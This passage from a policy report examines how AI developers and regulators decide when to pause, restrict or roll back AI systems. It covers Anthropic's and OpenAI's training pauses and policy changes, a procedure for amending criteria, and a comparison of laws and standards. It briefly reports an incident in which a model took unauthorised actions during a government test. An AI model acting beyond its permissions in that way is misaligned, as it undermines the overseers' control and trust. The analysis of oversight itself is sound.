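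- publish risk reports and submit them to external review.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the next model would come six weeks late, in January, and that more than 100 staff would move to safety work. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

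The policy lists none of these steps for this threshold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls them first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants it to slow down. Someone who had read only the policy could not have predicted the delay in early November, or cited the policy to object if it had never happened.

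### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced two restrictions on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The company had paused it for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was holding back its largest planned run until smaller ones had produced more evidence that its safeguards worked.

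OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy. Fortune reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at that threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise. It continued some training and testing of Astra under the strictest security rules and kept many other tasks paused until they could meet those rules, which falls short of a complete halt. But OpenAI had said only that Astra might have crossed the threshold, and its framework doesn't specify what to do in that case, which leaves the decision to the company. The retailer's criteria avoid this problem by specifying what happens when a deadline passes without an answer.

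Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the decision as a matter of judgement. The company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. eWeek reports that the company considers it out of date for models that can hack on their own. That may well be true, but outsiders now have to judge OpenAI by a document it has said it will replace.

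Anthropic also paused some training, six months after it dropped its commitment to pause. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that, less than three weeks later, the company disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

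### What this record suggests about written rules

Written rules changed what these companies built, but had less influence on their decisions to stop. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons, and in May 2025 it activated the safeguards the policy called for. Anthropic removed the rule that would have required a halt, and later halted some training anyway because something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused partly because of its threshold and partly because of an incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

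This record covers two companies over less than a year, and neither was bound by a rule that outsiders could enforce. It still suggests two tests for a rollback plan. The operator must be able to measure the signal before the decision is due, which Anthropic could not do for biological weapons. The operator must also be able to bear the consequences of the response, or it will be tempted to rewrite the rule. A developer that stops training, for example, may lose its place in the market. The refund agent's plan does better on both tests, because auditors can count corrections within days and a day in the approval phase costs $333.

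### Changing a criterion fairly

Operators have to be able to amend their criteria. The retailer might discover that corrections come in pairs, so the old threshold causes too many false alarms. But an operator can also amend a criterion because it has become inconvenient, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason was behind the change.

Anthropic's log (2026) contains several examples. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first put its new security standard into effect, it excluded some kinds of insider from the threats the standard had to withstand. On 10 February 2026 it said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research, and two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold.

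Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes, and some are good. One is that rushed tests are often poor. Still, the timing of the changes makes it hard to know how much these reasons influenced its decisions.

A fair procedure for loosening a criterion could have four rules:

1. **Put it in writing.** The proposal contains the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the evidence. It also lists which past alarms the new wording would have prevented, including any that turned out to be real.
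2. **Wait until no incident is open.** The old criterion governs the present rollback. An incident closes when investigators have recorded what caused it.
3. **Get a second signature.** The second person must not report to whoever proposed the change, or gain from the agent's autonomy.
4. **Keep the old version.** Anyone who relies on the criteria can see what changed and when.

At the retailer, the agent's manager may propose a change and the head of payment risk may approve it. The head of payment risk also has to deal with every false alarm and has a reason to want fewer, so an internal auditor should sign as well. If the auditors find that a faulty criterion caused the rollback, the incident is closed and both signers can approve the correction the same day. Making a criterion stricter needs only one signature and can happen at any time.

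Anthropic's procedure has most of these parts. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect and records the differences. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also preserves the original wording and target date of each safety goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. The procedure has no rule against changing a threshold while a model is close to it, and that rule would have mattered most in February.

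### Laws and official standards

Most official texts either require that someone be able to stop an AI system or give an authority the power to stop it, but few require anyone to decide beforehand what would justify stopping it.

| Text | Whom it covers | Ability to stop or restrict | Threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 20, 26 and 72 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Required | Not required for stopping |
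| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Required | Required, but the developer chooses it |
| California's SB 53 | The largest frontier developers | Not required | Developers must publish how they set theirs |
| NIST framework, MANAGE 2.4 | Anyone, voluntarily | Recommended | Not in the framework; a companion document recommends criteria |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Anyone, voluntarily | Recommended | Recommended for alerts |
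| US rules on planned changes to medical devices | Manufacturers that choose to use them | A change that fails its tests stays out | Required for updates, not for withdrawal |
| California's rules for driverless cars | Permit holders | The regulator can restrict, suspend or revoke | Not required for restrictions |

**The EU AI Act** applies its strictest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that a person can oversee it and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. That person must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much, which was the weakness in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must monitor it, and must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.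 Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan.

"Reason to think" is a judgement, and none of these articles requires anyone to define it with a number. Article 9 of the Act comes closer, because it requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Those are criteria for whether a system is ready. The Act doesn't require providers to use them to decide when to withdraw a system, though a sensible provider would.

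The four articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list does not include refunds, so these duties probably do not apply to the retailer's agent. They probably would if the retailer let the agent decide which customers could buy on credit.

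**The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI**, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a regression criterion. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and developers that sign it must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They may proceed only while they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with duties in the AI Act that have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Developers still set the risk levels themselves, so a reviewer has to ask whether they are strict enough.

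**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to explain how they set their capability thresholds. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their justification within 30 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and does not require a halt. Anthropic meets this duty through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is a better guide to what California can enforce than its Responsible Scaling Policy.

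Congress has passed no comparable law. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. Amodei has proposed legislation that includes outside testing and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

**NIST's AI Risk Management Framework** (2023) is voluntary guidance. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so. A plan with a named decision-maker and a tested off-switch would satisfy this item even if it set no thresholds. NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI recommends that organisations set specific criteria for deactivation and review them regularly.

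**Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI** (2026) is also voluntary. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, gradual deployment and continuous monitoring. It also suggests setting alert thresholds and matching the response to the severity of the alert, so that a minor alert leads to a later review and a serious one halts the agent until a person reviews it. It is the closest of the official texts here to the retailer's table of signals, thresholds and responses, although it leaves each organisation to choose the numbers.

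**US medical-device rules** let a manufacturer ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application to release a change that passes. It can't release a change that fails, and it may need a new application for one the plan doesn't cover. The retailer's agreed list of minor changes works in much the same way. These plans set out when a device may change, but not when doctors should stop relying on one that has got worse.

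**California's rules for driverless cars** come closest to the phases used for the refund agent. A company needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer the cars to the public. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or revoke each permit separately, so Cruise lost its driverless permits but kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Rules adopted in 2026 also let the department take smaller steps, such as limiting how many cars a company runs, where they drive or how fast they go. The department acts when it judges the cars an unreasonable risk to the public, and it doesn't have to name a crash rate in advance. But because it is an outside body, it can impose a rollback on a company that doesn't want one.

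The retailer has no such regulator, but it could make its criteria binding by writing them into a contract, for example with the insurer that covers its losses from wrong payments. The insurer could then refuse a claim if the retailer had ignored an alarm, or had loosened a threshold without telling the insurer.
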